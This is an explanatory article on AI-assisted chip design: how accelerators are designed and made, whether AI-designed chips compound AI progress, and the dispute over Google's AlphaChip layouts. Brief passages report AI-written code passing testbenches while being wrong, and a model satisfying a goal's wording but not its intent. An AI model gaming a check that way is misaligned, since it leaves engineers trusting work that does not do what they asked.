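# AI systems that design AI chips, and whether the gains compound

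## How an AI chip is designed, made and put to use

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI developers use them for training, which sets a model's parameters, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers.

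Since the 1980s, chip designers have relied on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a written description of a circuit into a layout that a factory can make, and checks the result. Over the past decade, developers have added machine learning to these tools, so AI systems now help design the chips that later AI systems will run on. If the better chips lead to better AI, the gains could compound. Whether they do depends partly on how chips are designed and made, because AI helps far more at some stages than at others.

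### One small circuit

Neural networks run mostly on multiplications and additions, so an accelerator contains many copies of one small circuit, the multiplier. It works like long multiplication on paper, but in binary digits (bits). To multiply two 8-bit numbers, the circuit first multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other. The product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1, so an AND gate can compute it. A logic gate like this is a handful of transistors that turns input bits into an output bit. *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* (2025) describes a plain version with an 8×8 array of AND gates. The 64 resulting bits, called partial products, fall into columns of ones, twos, fours and so on, and the tallest column holds eight bits.

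Next the circuit adds them up. A full adder takes three bits from one column and returns two, one in the same column and one carried to the next. Layers of these adders form a compressor tree, which shrinks the columns until none holds more than two bits, and a final adder sums the two remaining rows into the 16-bit product. *A Compression Tree Generation Method for High Performance VLSI Datapaths* (Giacomotto, 2026) uses the rule that each layer can cut the tallest column to two thirds of its height at best, rounded up. A column of eight bits shrinks to six, then four, three and two, so the tree needs four layers.

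Designers can wire the tree in many ways that all give the same product. A Wallace tree compresses as many bits as possible in each layer, while a Dadda tree compresses only as many as it must. Xue, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *AC-Refiner* that the number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the width of the inputs. These circuits differ in power, performance and area (PPA), the three quantities engineers use to judge a circuit.

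### From an idea to code

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the path from first idea to volume production into thirteen steps. It starts with a specification, in which managers and senior engineers decide what the chip is for, how much faster and more energy-efficient than its predecessor it must be, what it may cost and when it must ship. At this stage the company has to guess which number formats customers will want the multiplier to support. If it guesses wrong, the chip will work but nobody will buy it. Wong and colleagues also reckon that a one-year delay can end a project in a market where performance doubles every few years.

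Architects then divide the chip into blocks. They choose how many multipliers to include, how much memory to put beside them and how wide to make the connections. Many accelerators arrange their multipliers in a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply two numbers, add the result to a running sum and pass data to their neighbours. Architects compare alternatives in simulation, which is called design-space exploration. If they provide too little memory bandwidth, the multipliers will sit idle waiting for data, and the later design stages cannot make up for it.

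Engineers next write the design as code, usually in a language named SystemVerilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) code describes how data moves in each tick of the chip's clock from one set of one-bit memories (registers) through some logic to the next. A multiplier can be written as a single line of RTL that multiplies A by B, or as pages that spell out the tree. Giacomotto, an engineer at the chip company Ampere, notes that the single line rarely suits a matrix accelerator, which fuses many products into one sum. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in a modern system-on-chip is custom, and the rest consists of licensed blocks such as memory controllers. Engineers can fix an error in RTL by editing the code, provided someone finds it soon.

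Verification checks that a design does what its specification demands before anyone manufactures it. Engineers build a testbench, a program that feeds the simulated design millions of random but legal inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a simulator can try them all. A 64-bit multiplier has about 3.4 × 10^38, too many to simulate, so engineers need formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input. Proof software can't handle large blocks, so most of a chip gets the random tests. Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects by Siemens, which sells verification software. Wong and colleagues say it takes up to 70%.

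When the tests have covered enough of the design, managers freeze the RTL, and any later change must be verified again. Software teams start writing firmware before the chip is manufactured. They load the design onto field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are reconfigurable chips that can imitate it, although they run more slowly than the finished chip will.

### From code to layout

Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Engineers set targets for speed, area and power, and a synthesis tool builds the netlist from standard cells, which are ready-made gate layouts supplied by the factory. The library for a leading process contains tens of thousands of these cells, including several strengths of the same gate. The synthesis tool can introduce errors, so a second program runs an equivalence check to prove that the netlist and the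 RTL behave identically for every input.

Speed here is measured by the critical path, the slowest route a signal takes between two registers, which limits how fast the clock can run. A path of 0.2 nanoseconds allows at most 5 GHz. The tool can shorten the path by restructuring the logic or by swapping in stronger gates, which take up more room and leak more power. Xue and colleagues measured this trade-off on systolic arrays of 8-bit multipliers, using open-source tools and an old 45-nanometre cell library.

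| Multiplier in the array | Target | Delay (ns) | Area (µm²) | Delay × area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace tree | speed | 1.049 | 18,896 | 19,820 |
| Wallace tree | balance | 1.285 | 14,816 | 19,032 |
| ArithmeticTree (earlier AI method) | balance | 1.116 | 14,144 | 15,788 |
| AC-Refiner | balance | 1.048 | 14,432 | 15,123 |

The relaxed Wallace array is 22% slower than the fast one and 22% smaller, so it trades speed for area. A designer could fit about 27% more of the smaller arrays on the same piece of silicon, but together they would do only about 4% more work per second. AC-Refiner's array matches the fast Wallace array in delay with 24% less area. This is a real improvement because neither measure gets worse, although the comparison leaves out power. The Wallace tree dates from 1964, however, and is easy to beat. Compared with ArithmeticTree, AC-Refiner improves delay times area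 by 4%.

A block's standard-cell area is the total area of its gates. A chip also needs memories, wiring and connections to the outside world, so cutting the multipliers' standard-cell area by 10% reduces the chip's total area by less than 10%.

Physical design turns the netlist into a layout. Engineers and layout tools draw a floorplan for the large blocks, place millions of cells in rows, distribute power and the clock signal, and route the wires. Wires now cause more delay than gates on advanced chips, so the compressor tree that seemed fastest before layout can prove slower than an alternative once wire lengths are known. If a path misses its timing target, the team must go back to resize gates, move cells or, at worst, rewrite RTL.

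In sign-off, the last check before manufacturing, software confirms that the layout obeys the factory's geometric rules, that it implements the intended circuit, that every signal arrives on time across the expected range of voltages and temperatures, and that each transistor gets enough current. Fixing a violation at this stage delays the project, but missing one can ruin the manufactured chips.

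### From layout to computing power

Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory, called a foundry. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip. Wong and colleagues put the cost of one set for an advanced process at tens of millions of dollars. Making new masks to fix a bug, called a respin, also adds months, so design teams spend heavily on checking the design before tape-out. Fabrication then takes months and thousands of processing steps.

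Engineers test the first chips on special boards to find faults that did not appear in simulation. They can work around some faults in firmware, but others require a new version of the chip, called a stepping. A small repair may change only the masks for the wiring, while a major one sends the team back through verification and physical design. First versions rarely go into production. Siemens reports that in 2026 only 5% of survey respondents on non-FPGA projects had first-silicon success, meaning that no respin was needed, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey drew especially many people from processor and accelerator projects, so the figure is relevant to AI chips but may not hold for chips in general. Siemens does not claim to know why the rate fell.

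Manufacturing flaws cost less than design flaws. Foundry processes vary slightly from chip to chip, so companies sort the chips by speed, switch off defective parts and sell the slower or partly disabled chips at a discount.

Engineers mount the working chips on boards with memory and networking, and test and approve the drivers. Programmers write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. Production then ramps up and the machines go into data centres. A better multiplier circuit doesn't add to anyone's computing power until the machines that contain it are running there.

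### Where automated search works

In an automated search, a program proposes a design, a tool scores it, and the program uses the score to propose a better one. This works well when scoring is fast, takes little compute, and accurately predicts how the finished chip will behave.

The multiplier comes close to the ideal. AC-Refiner uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to generate compressor trees as if they were images. A repair procedure fixes illegal trees, a second network predicts how good each tree will be and guides the generation, and synthesis tools measure a sample of the results. The search took 3,000 synthesis runs, and Xue and colleagues formally verified the multipliers they compared. The network's bad guesses do no harm, because formal verification catches incorrect circuits and synthesis identifies poor ones. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*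 (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the general answer to concerns about using fallible AI in chip design, with the AI suggesting designs and deterministic tools deciding which to accept.

Block placement also suits search, because a tool can measure wire length and timing. Much of architecture suits it too. Wong and colleagues say that design-space exploration increasingly uses AI because a simulator can score each combination of memory sizes and bus widths on power, performance and area (PPA).

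A score that is quick to compute can differ from how the finished chip turns out. Giacomotto estimated from gate counts that Dadda trees need 8% to 25% less logic than Wallace trees, but added that the benefit is typically far smaller after a production EDA flow, because the tools shrink the Wallace trees more. An AI trained on the estimate would pursue savings that mostly disappear in the finished design. Giacomotto also considers modern synthesis tools very good at standalone multipliers already, so there is probably more room for improvement in fused dot products. Synthesis gives a more accurate score than counting gates, and a full layout is more accurate still, but each takes longer, so the search can try fewer designs.

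A testbench checks only a sample of the possible inputs, so a language model can write RTL that passes the testbench but is wrong on other inputs. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 44.2% of the AI-written designs that passed their testbenches failed a formal equivalence check. This check establishes whether a design is correct when there is a trusted reference design to compare it with. A new block may not have one, and someone then has to specify what "correct" means before any tool can test for it.

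An automated search can't score some failures until the chip exists. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can still fail when firmware, power and real workloads interact, even if every block is correct, every test passes and the software boots on an emulator. The specification is even harder to score. A company learns whether it chose the right number formats when customers run models that did not exist at the time of the choice. A search can't wait that long to score each attempt, and people still make those decisions.

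### The hardware loop

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes a feedback loop in which AI models run on processors that engineers designed with AI's help, and then help design the next processors. This hardware loop can be split into four links, each of which can fail separately.

1. AI improves a chip design. This fails if engineers with ordinary tools would have found an equally good design, or if the gain exists only in an estimate.
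2. The better design gives more computing power. Smaller multipliers add little to a chip whose multipliers spend their time waiting for memory, and a design that never reaches production adds nothing.
3. More computing power gives better AI. The owner may spend it on serving more customers instead, or find that a larger training run improves the model only slightly.
4. The better AI improves the next design by more than the old AI would have. This fails if the easy savings are gone, or if the remaining work lies in stages where AI is of little help. It depends on the returns to research, meaning how many doublings of chip efficiency follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort.

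Gains compound only if each turn of the loop makes the next gain larger or earlier than it would otherwise have been. A break in any of the four links stops this. For example, an AI tool might cut the area of a multiplier by 10%. Every later chip keeps the saving, and some of those chips train the next AI. If that AI finds no more savings than its predecessor would have found, and no sooner, the loop is complete but the gain is a one-off.

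Writers who disagree about the loop sometimes mean different things by it. Tom's Hardware describes it as already under way, with people still in charge of architecture. At the end of 2025, Zang and colleagues called it a distant vision, but they meant AI agents designing the chips used to train stronger agents. Both can be right. AI's help with today's accelerators is enough for a loop to exist, but it does not show whether a better accelerator has yet made the next improvement come faster.

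## Three views of what AI-designed chips will do to AI progress

People who accept that a hardware loop exists disagree about what it will do. The dispute goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now talk about recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that people mostly connect this term with AI systems writing code.

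Good wrote about design, but an AI chip also has to be manufactured and installed in a data centre before anyone can use it to train a better model. The founders of Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design company, think AI can shorten this cycle enough for chips and models to improve together. Researchers at Forethought, who study how advanced AI could change the world, expect AI to speed up its own software first and its chips later. Several chip-design researchers expect AI to make engineers far more productive, but they think human judgement, factories and physics will limit the gains.

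### The loop is closing and will compound

At Google, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini created AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges the components of a chip. Google has used it in four generations of TPU. In 2025 they founded Ricursive to apply AI to every stage of chip design. They explain their reasoning in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast interview with one of the company's investors.

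They start from the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train and run them. If chips do more work for the same money, developers get better AI. Goldie points out that engineers first built GPUs for graphics, and AI developers later repurposed them for neural networks. She thinks designing chips and models for each other would get more useful work out of the same hardware.

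Mirhoseini says engineers can do little of this joint design today because chips take too long. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the design time for a chip on a leading-edge process at 18 to 36 months. Suppose researchers find that their models work just as well with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. A 4-bit multiplier needs 16 AND gates for its partial products, compared with 64 for an 8-bit multiplier, so a chip built for the new format could hold many more multipliers. If the design takes three years, researchers may have moved on to another format before the chip arrives. If it takes a few weeks, the chip still needs months in the factory, but its designers have to guess much less about what the models will need.

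Mirhoseini says more efficient computation "bends the curve for our scaling law". A model still gains the same amount from a given quantity of computation, but the computation costs less. LeBigData's *Ricursive lève 335 M$ et atteint 4 milliards de valorisation* reports the founders' view that better-matched chips could deliver ten times the performance at equal cost. With such chips, a $1 billion training budget would buy as much computation as $10 billion buys now. The developer would reach the next generation of AI sooner, and that AI would help design the next chip.

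The founders' best evidence for this last step is AlphaChip's record. Goldie says that with each TPU generation, Google's engineers used AlphaChip for more of the chip and its lead over the ordinary layouts grew. She attributes the growing lead to the number of blocks it had trained on. This is evidence that an AI designer improves with practice, but it doesn't show that better chips produced a better designer, as the hardware loop requires. The practice could have had the same effect even if the TPUs had never become faster.

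Customers' chip designs are confidential, so Ricursive plans to train its systems on synthetic ones, which it can generate in much larger numbers. It also wants to optimise stages of the design process together. Engineers usually divide a chip into dozens of blocks and improve each one separately, whereas Ricursive's software optimises the entire chip at once, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Optimising the entire chip could find savings that engineers working on separate blocks can't see, such as shortening one block's wires by moving another block.

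Ricursive's plan has three phases. It will first sell faster chip design to existing chip companies, and Mirhoseini gives Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek as examples of possible customers. Next it would design chips for any company with a large enough workload. Goldie calls this "designless", after "fabless" companies such as Nvidia, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Finally, Ricursive would use the tools itself. "Why not build our own chips? Why not train our own models?" Goldie asks in Hawley's *Ricursive Intelligence Secures $4B Valuation for AI-Driven Chip Design* (2026).

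Only in the last phase would one company both design chips with AI and use them to improve that AI. Until then, customers decide how to use their chips, and several of the founders' examples, such as hearing aids and augmented-reality headsets, have little to do with training AI. Ricursive could therefore succeed as a business without speeding up AI progress much.

Cost may also limit the number of custom chips. Sequoia puts the average cost of designing a chip for a 3-nanometre process at $600–650 million, of which 50–70% is human labour. If AI did all of that labour for free, the design would still cost roughly $180–325 million. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on inference could afford that, but most companies couldn't. Chips on older processes cost less to design, and cheaper labour would open up the most new uses there.

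Investors have put $335 million into the plan. Ricursive launched in December 2025 with $35 million at a valuation of $750 million, and in January 2026 it raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the January round, and Nvidia's venture arm took part. The company had fewer than ten employees at the time, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. It also had no chip on the market and no public benchmarks, as CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out. The valuation therefore rested on the founders' record and on hopes for the idea.

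The founders and their investors profit if customers believe that chip design is what holds AI back. Sequoia led the first funding round and published the interview and the figures on design time and cost. Another investor, Radical Ventures, uses the boldest wording. Its *Ricursive Intelligence* promises development cycles that shrink "from years to weeks" and "rapidly compounding performance gains".

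Goldie went further at a conference in October 2026, where she spoke of designing a chip in a week. Infobae reports that she expects demand for computation to grow at least 10,000-fold within five years. She argues that the industry can't build 10,000 times as many data centres, so it needs chips that make better use of data centres, factories and wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries print chips. This partly answers the objection that factories are the real bottleneck, because a better design gets more computation out of each wafer. But the hoped-for tenfold gain would still leave a 1,000-fold gap. Chip efficiency alone could keep up with demand only if engineers found a tenfold gain every 15 months. Goldie doesn't claim that they will, and more factories and better software would presumably have to supply much of the rest.

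If this view is right, design times for leading AI chips should fall from years to weeks. Companies should then release more kinds of chips, each designed for particular models, and each generation should improve on the last by a wider margin or arrive sooner.

### Software first, chips later

AI developers can also improve AI without changing the chips, through better training methods, model structures, data or code. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could speed up its own progress through feedback loops in software, chip technology or chip production, and that the software loop would probably start first because it has the shortest delays.

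A researcher can test a new training method on machines that are already running and, if it works, copy it to all of them. Designing one leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, according to Sequoia. If a developer released a better model every four months, it would release between four and nine models before the chip was ready to manufacture, and each model could help build the next.

Goldie and Mirhoseini describe the same mismatch between fast models and slow chips and want to remove it. People who expect software to lead think much of the mismatch will remain. AI can replace months of an engineer's work with hours of computation, but it can't replace the thousands of processing steps in a foundry that way.

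Chips still matter on this view. A model that is better at research and programming is likely to be better at chip design too, so progress in software can also improve hardware. Software research also needs computation for experiments. If researchers run out of improvements they can find on their existing machines, faster AI-designed chips would let them run more and larger experiments, prolonging an acceleration that began without those chips.

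The software loop is further along, judging by public evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that by its own figures Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

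METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later estimated how much this help had sped Anthropic up. Salvaggio reports that METR found Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR considered most useful. Even if the estimate is right, the doubling in pace could be a one-off gain unless the pace rises again as the models improve.

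Researchers disagree about whether that will happen. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that people have used models to help write the next generation for years, and that attempts to have models train and improve new ones have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. He expects research to speed up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The survey is weak evidence about chips, because the experts were judging what could happen and the question was about AI research in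 general.

Mirhoseini says that language models will be very useful for some stages of chip design, but that a large part of the work is optimisation over huge networks of components, which needs specialised AI. If she is right, a model could become excellent at programming without becoming much better at laying out a chip. However, a model that programs well enough could also write the specialised optimiser, which would reduce the advantage of a company like Ricursive.

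On the software-first view, AI progress should speed up well before AI-designed chips are common enough to explain it. The chips should contribute later, and their effect should grow over years as companies replace the machines in their data centres.

### A strong tool within limits

Many chip-design researchers see AI as the latest in a long series of design tools. Tom's Hardware interviewed three of them for *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*: Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar of the University of California, Berkeley, and Igor Markov, who has worked on EDA software for years.

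None of them thinks the tools are weak. Nikolić and Karandikar worked on ArchAgent, which is built on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In AlphaEvolve, language models write programs and an automatic test scores them. They used ArchAgent to design a cache replacement policy, which decides what data to throw out when a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, fills up. In two days ArchAgent produced a policy that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% on recordings of Google's workloads, measured by the speed-up in instructions completed per clock cycle. Karandikar calls this a "first sign of life" for the idea that language models can design new logic, not just adjust the settings of existing designs.

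On an older set of single-core benchmarks that researchers had already worked on heavily, ArchAgent took 18 days to gain another 0.9%, which was nine times as long for about a sixth of the gain. The workloads differ, so the comparison is only a rough measure of diminishing returns, but it fits the expectation that AI finds large savings mainly where people have not looked hard. The comparison also concerns a policy for general-purpose processors, and AI accelerators may have more or less room for improvement. Markov suspects they have more, because engineers have not yet optimised them systematically and their regular structure suits optimisation.

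ArchAgent still involves "a lot of human guidance," Karandikar says. The researchers supplied the high-level ideas and steered the model, which worked out the details. Markov adds that a model needs a formal, unambiguous statement of the goal. If an engineer just asks for the best chip for AI, he says, the model will produce something that satisfies the wording but not the intent. The engineer will add a condition to rule it out, and the next attempt will go wrong in another way.

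Goldie tells a story about AlphaChip that supports Markov's point. She and Mirhoseini first trained it to minimise a simple estimate of wire length used in academic papers. This annoyed Google's TPU engineers, who cared about the length of the actual routed wires, congestion, timing, power and area. The system became useful after the engineers helped write a better score. AI may eventually learn to write such scores, but in this case the knowledge of what makes a good chip came from people who had built them.

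Markov's examples of everyday benefits are modest. Engineers sometimes describe a chip's power network in ordinary language, and someone must then translate that into a formal description that a tool can use. AI has cut the translation from a couple of days to a couple of hours, although an engineer must still check the result. He is more hopeful about AI that supervises the whole design flow, for instance by stopping a run that is bound to fail. The EDA company Synopsys reports larger gains. It says DSO.ai, its AI tool for exploring design options, has more than tripled productivity and cut power use by up to 25% for some customers. These are the company's own figures, and the 25% saving is the best case.

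Manufacturing also limits the gains. A design tool chooses among the circuits that a foundry's process can make, and it can't shrink the transistors or speed up fabrication. Siemens found in its survey that few designs work the first time, and engineers who repair a failed chip draw on experience of faults that no simulator predicted. An AI system could learn from those failures too, but learning from each one takes months and requires a set of masks.

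Nikolić and his colleagues don't quantify these limits or claim they are permanent. Karandikar says people can rework other parts of the design flow to suit AI. When engineers move a design to a new manufacturing process, they tend to assume the old arrangement is still close to the best. Nikolić thinks AI may be free of that habit, a hope he shares with Goldie. He also expects engineers to spend the time they save on more ambitious designs, including AI chips, so faster design may lead to more design work rather than smaller teams.

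Markov expects steady progress, whereas Ricursive's Mirhoseini expects it to accelerate. Markov notes that routing wires, placing components and synthesising logic all once seemed to require human intelligence, and that ordinary software now does them. "We are just moving along the straight line," he says. If he is right, teams should produce more and better chips each year, people should still write the specifications, and AI-designed chips should add to AI progress without accelerating it.

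### Questions that evidence could answer

The three views can all be partly right, since AI might design excellent circuits that take years to reach a data centre. They part on these factual questions:

1. When an AI system and an experienced team with ordinary tools design the same circuit, which version has the better power, performance and area after full layout, or on the manufactured chip? If the AI's lead disappears by then, the loop fails at its first link.
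2. Which steps between specification and tape-out can AI finish without an engineer correcting the result, and how often do the resulting chips work the first time? Ricursive's plan requires nearly all of the steps, while Markov and Karandikar expect people to keep setting the goals.
3. When a new accelerator does more computation per dollar or per watt than the last one, how much of the gain comes from its design, and how much from a finer manufacturing process or better memory? The smaller the share from design, the less AI designers can add.
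4. How many months pass between a design improvement and its use in data centres, and how many of them can AI remove? A long remainder would favour the software-first view.
5. How much more work can AI-written software get out of chips that companies have already installed? Large, quick gains would also favour the software-first view.
6. How high are the returns to research on chip efficiency, and are they falling? Low or quickly falling returns would support those who see AI as a tool with bounded gains.
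7. Do AI systems that developers trained on better chips find larger design savings than their predecessors, or find them sooner? To answer this, researchers would have to separate the effect of faster chips from that of more training examples, which the reported record of AlphaChip does not do.

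## AlphaChip and the dispute over machine-learned chip layouts

Google says its chip-layout system, AlphaChip, produces better layouts than its engineers do. The first step in the hardware loop is for AI-made layouts to beat what a good team gets from ordinary tools, and outsiders could test this because Google published the method and much of the code. On public chip designs, they found that AlphaChip's layouts mostly weren't better. Google and the outside testers have argued ever since about whether those tests were fair.

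### The placement problem

Each block of a large chip holds millions of standard cells and up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories. Placement means choosing where they all go. Engineers worry most about the macros, because a badly placed memory forces many wires to detour and later design steps have to work around it.

The number of possible layouts is enormous. Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides use as a test case, has 133 macros. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, the first macro could go in any of 900 squares, the second in any of the remaining 899, and so on. That makes about 10^388 arrangements, including those in which macros overlap. *MaskPlace* (Lai, Mu and Luo, 2022) puts the size of the design space at ten to the power of a few thousand. A commercial tool can take many hours to measure the power and timing of just one layout.

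Two older kinds of automatic layout method matter for the dispute. Simulated annealing starts from some layout and moves or swaps macros at random. It keeps the changes that help and, to avoid getting stuck, some that hurt, though it accepts fewer of these as the run goes on. Analytic placers such as RePlAce treat the components as electric charges that push each other apart while the wires pull them together. Both kinds start from scratch on each new block, using nothing from the blocks they placed before.

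### How AlphaChip places macros

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) wanted a method that improves with experience. They described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, and set out the steps in a 2020 preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Each action places one macro on the grid.

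The program treats the netlist as a graph, with components as nodes and wires as edges. It groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters. A graph neural network then builds a short numerical description of each component from its type, its size and the components it connects to.

The program places the macros one at a time, largest first. For each one, a second network, called the policy, gives every square on the grid a probability. A mask rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or pack the area too tightly, and the program chooses among the rest. After the last macro, a simple simulation places the clusters of standard cells as if springs joined the connected ones.

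Only then does the program receive a reward. It needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from, so it can't wait hours for a commercial tool to score each one. It uses a quick estimate instead, called the proxy cost:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

To estimate the length of each wire, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains everything the wire connects, then adds the rectangle's width and height. Congestion measures how crowded the routes are in the busiest parts of the layout, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count toward the cost. The preprint capped density at 60% in each square, but later versions include density in the cost.

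A third network predicts the reward before the layout is finished. Training then makes the choices behind the layout more likely if the finished layout is better than predicted, and less likely if it is worse. The training rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

### A placement by hand

A simple example uses a grid of three by three squares. The logic sits in the middle square, and one wire runs from it to each of three memories. Two memories already sit to the left and right of the logic, and the program must place the third. The logic and each memory take up half a square each, and a square has room for four wires to cross its edge.

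The wire-length rule counts squares. For each wire, it gives

(highest column − lowest column + 1) + (highest row − lowest row + 1)

The wires to the left and right memories each span two columns and one row, so each counts as 3. If the third memory goes directly above the logic, its wire also counts as 3 and the total is 9. The longest possible total is 18, because each wire could span three columns and three rows. Dividing 9 by 18 gives a wire length of 0.5. Three wires cross the edge of the middle square, so congestion is 3/4, or 0.75. The fullest square is half full, so density is 0.5. With congestion and density each weighted at 0.5, the cost is 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 1.125.

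| Position of the third memory | Wire length | Congestion | Density | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same square as the logic | 0.444 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.194 |
| Directly above the logic | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| In a corner | 0.556 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.181 |

Sharing a square with the logic gives the shortest wires but the highest cost, because it fills the square completely. If the predicted cost was 1.16, training will favour the moves that led to the layout with a cost of 1.125 and discourage those that led to the other two.

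A computer could try all 504 ways to put three memories on nine squares. On a real block, AlphaChip tries only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts and gets one score for a sequence of perhaps 133 placements, so it can't easily tell which placements were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for this, saying it needs too many samples to learn.

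### Practice on earlier chips

Google uses pre-training to reduce the training needed for each new chip block. In the preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues generated 10,000 placements of five accelerator blocks and trained the graph network to predict how each placement would score. They then trained the whole system on up to 20 TPU blocks before applying it to a new one. Results on the new block improved as the number of training blocks rose from 2 to 5 to 20.

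A pre-trained system can place a new block in less than a second, and a few hours of further training on that block (fine-tuning) improve the result. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to critics, says that on Ariane a system without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained one produced in 6.

### Google's results

The preprint compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing on five TPU blocks. By the quick estimates, annealing's wires were 14.4% longer on average and its congestion was 24.1% higher. RePlAce ran faster than AlphaChip, but its layouts for three of the five blocks missed the timing or congestion limits by too much to be usable. AlphaChip took under six hours to match or beat layouts that had taken engineers several weeks. The EDA specialist Groeneveld was sceptical of that comparison. In slides for the 2022 ISPD conference on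 physical design, he put question marks beside a claim that manual placement took six weeks.

Google added a note in June 2021 to Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saying that an improved version of the method had gone into production for the next TPUs. According to the timeline in Goldie and colleagues, Google sent TPU v5e to the factory with 10 AlphaChip layouts in August 2020, v5p with 15 in September 2021, and Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, with 25 in October 2022. Seven more layouts went into Axion, a general-purpose processor. The phone-chip company MediaTek says it has extended AlphaChip for its own most advanced chips.

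Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) compares the wire length of AlphaChip's layouts with that of the TPU team's. The Decoder reports that AlphaChip used 3.2% less wire than the human experts for v5e, and Google says the margin widened with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* points out that people still did most of the work on these chips, while AlphaChip handled a limited set of blocks.

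Cutting wire length by 3.2% saves some power and delay in the affected blocks, but it doesn't make the chip 3.2% faster, because the chip still has the same multipliers and memory.

### The critics and their interests

The first challenge came from Google employees, who claimed in a 2022 paper called *Stronger Baselines* that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. A Google committee declined to publish the paper, saying the experiments did not support its conclusions.

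Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), of the University of California, San Diego, then presented their own tests at a conference, and the results were again unfavourable. Igor Markov, who expects AI to bring only steady progress in chip design, drew on both studies in a critique that *Communications of the ACM* published in November 2024. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied the same month. In December 2025 an IEEE journal accepted *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a much larger version of the San Diego study that the team designed to answer the reply.

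Nobody in this dispute is neutral. Goldie and Mirhoseini invented AlphaChip and have since founded Ricursive. They say that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* but did not disclose this in his critique, and that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, which Google claimed to have beaten. The published code and data are therefore better evidence than anyone's assurances.

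### Did the critics run AlphaChip properly?

Goldie and colleagues make four main complaints about the 2023 tests. The complaints are serious enough that the tests would prove little without the San Diego team's further work.

The most important complaint is that the San Diego team did no pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing a version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that was never trained on a game of Go. The team answers that Google had not released scripts for pre-training at the time, and that Google stated in its 2022 documentation that training from scratch gave comparable or better results on Ariane. For the updated study, Cheng and colleagues used the model that Google released in August 2024, which was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

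Pre-training helped less than Google had reported. On Ariane, the models with and without pre-training took a similar time to reach a good layout. Pre-training did help on a version of Ariane four times the size, which the model without it failed to learn.

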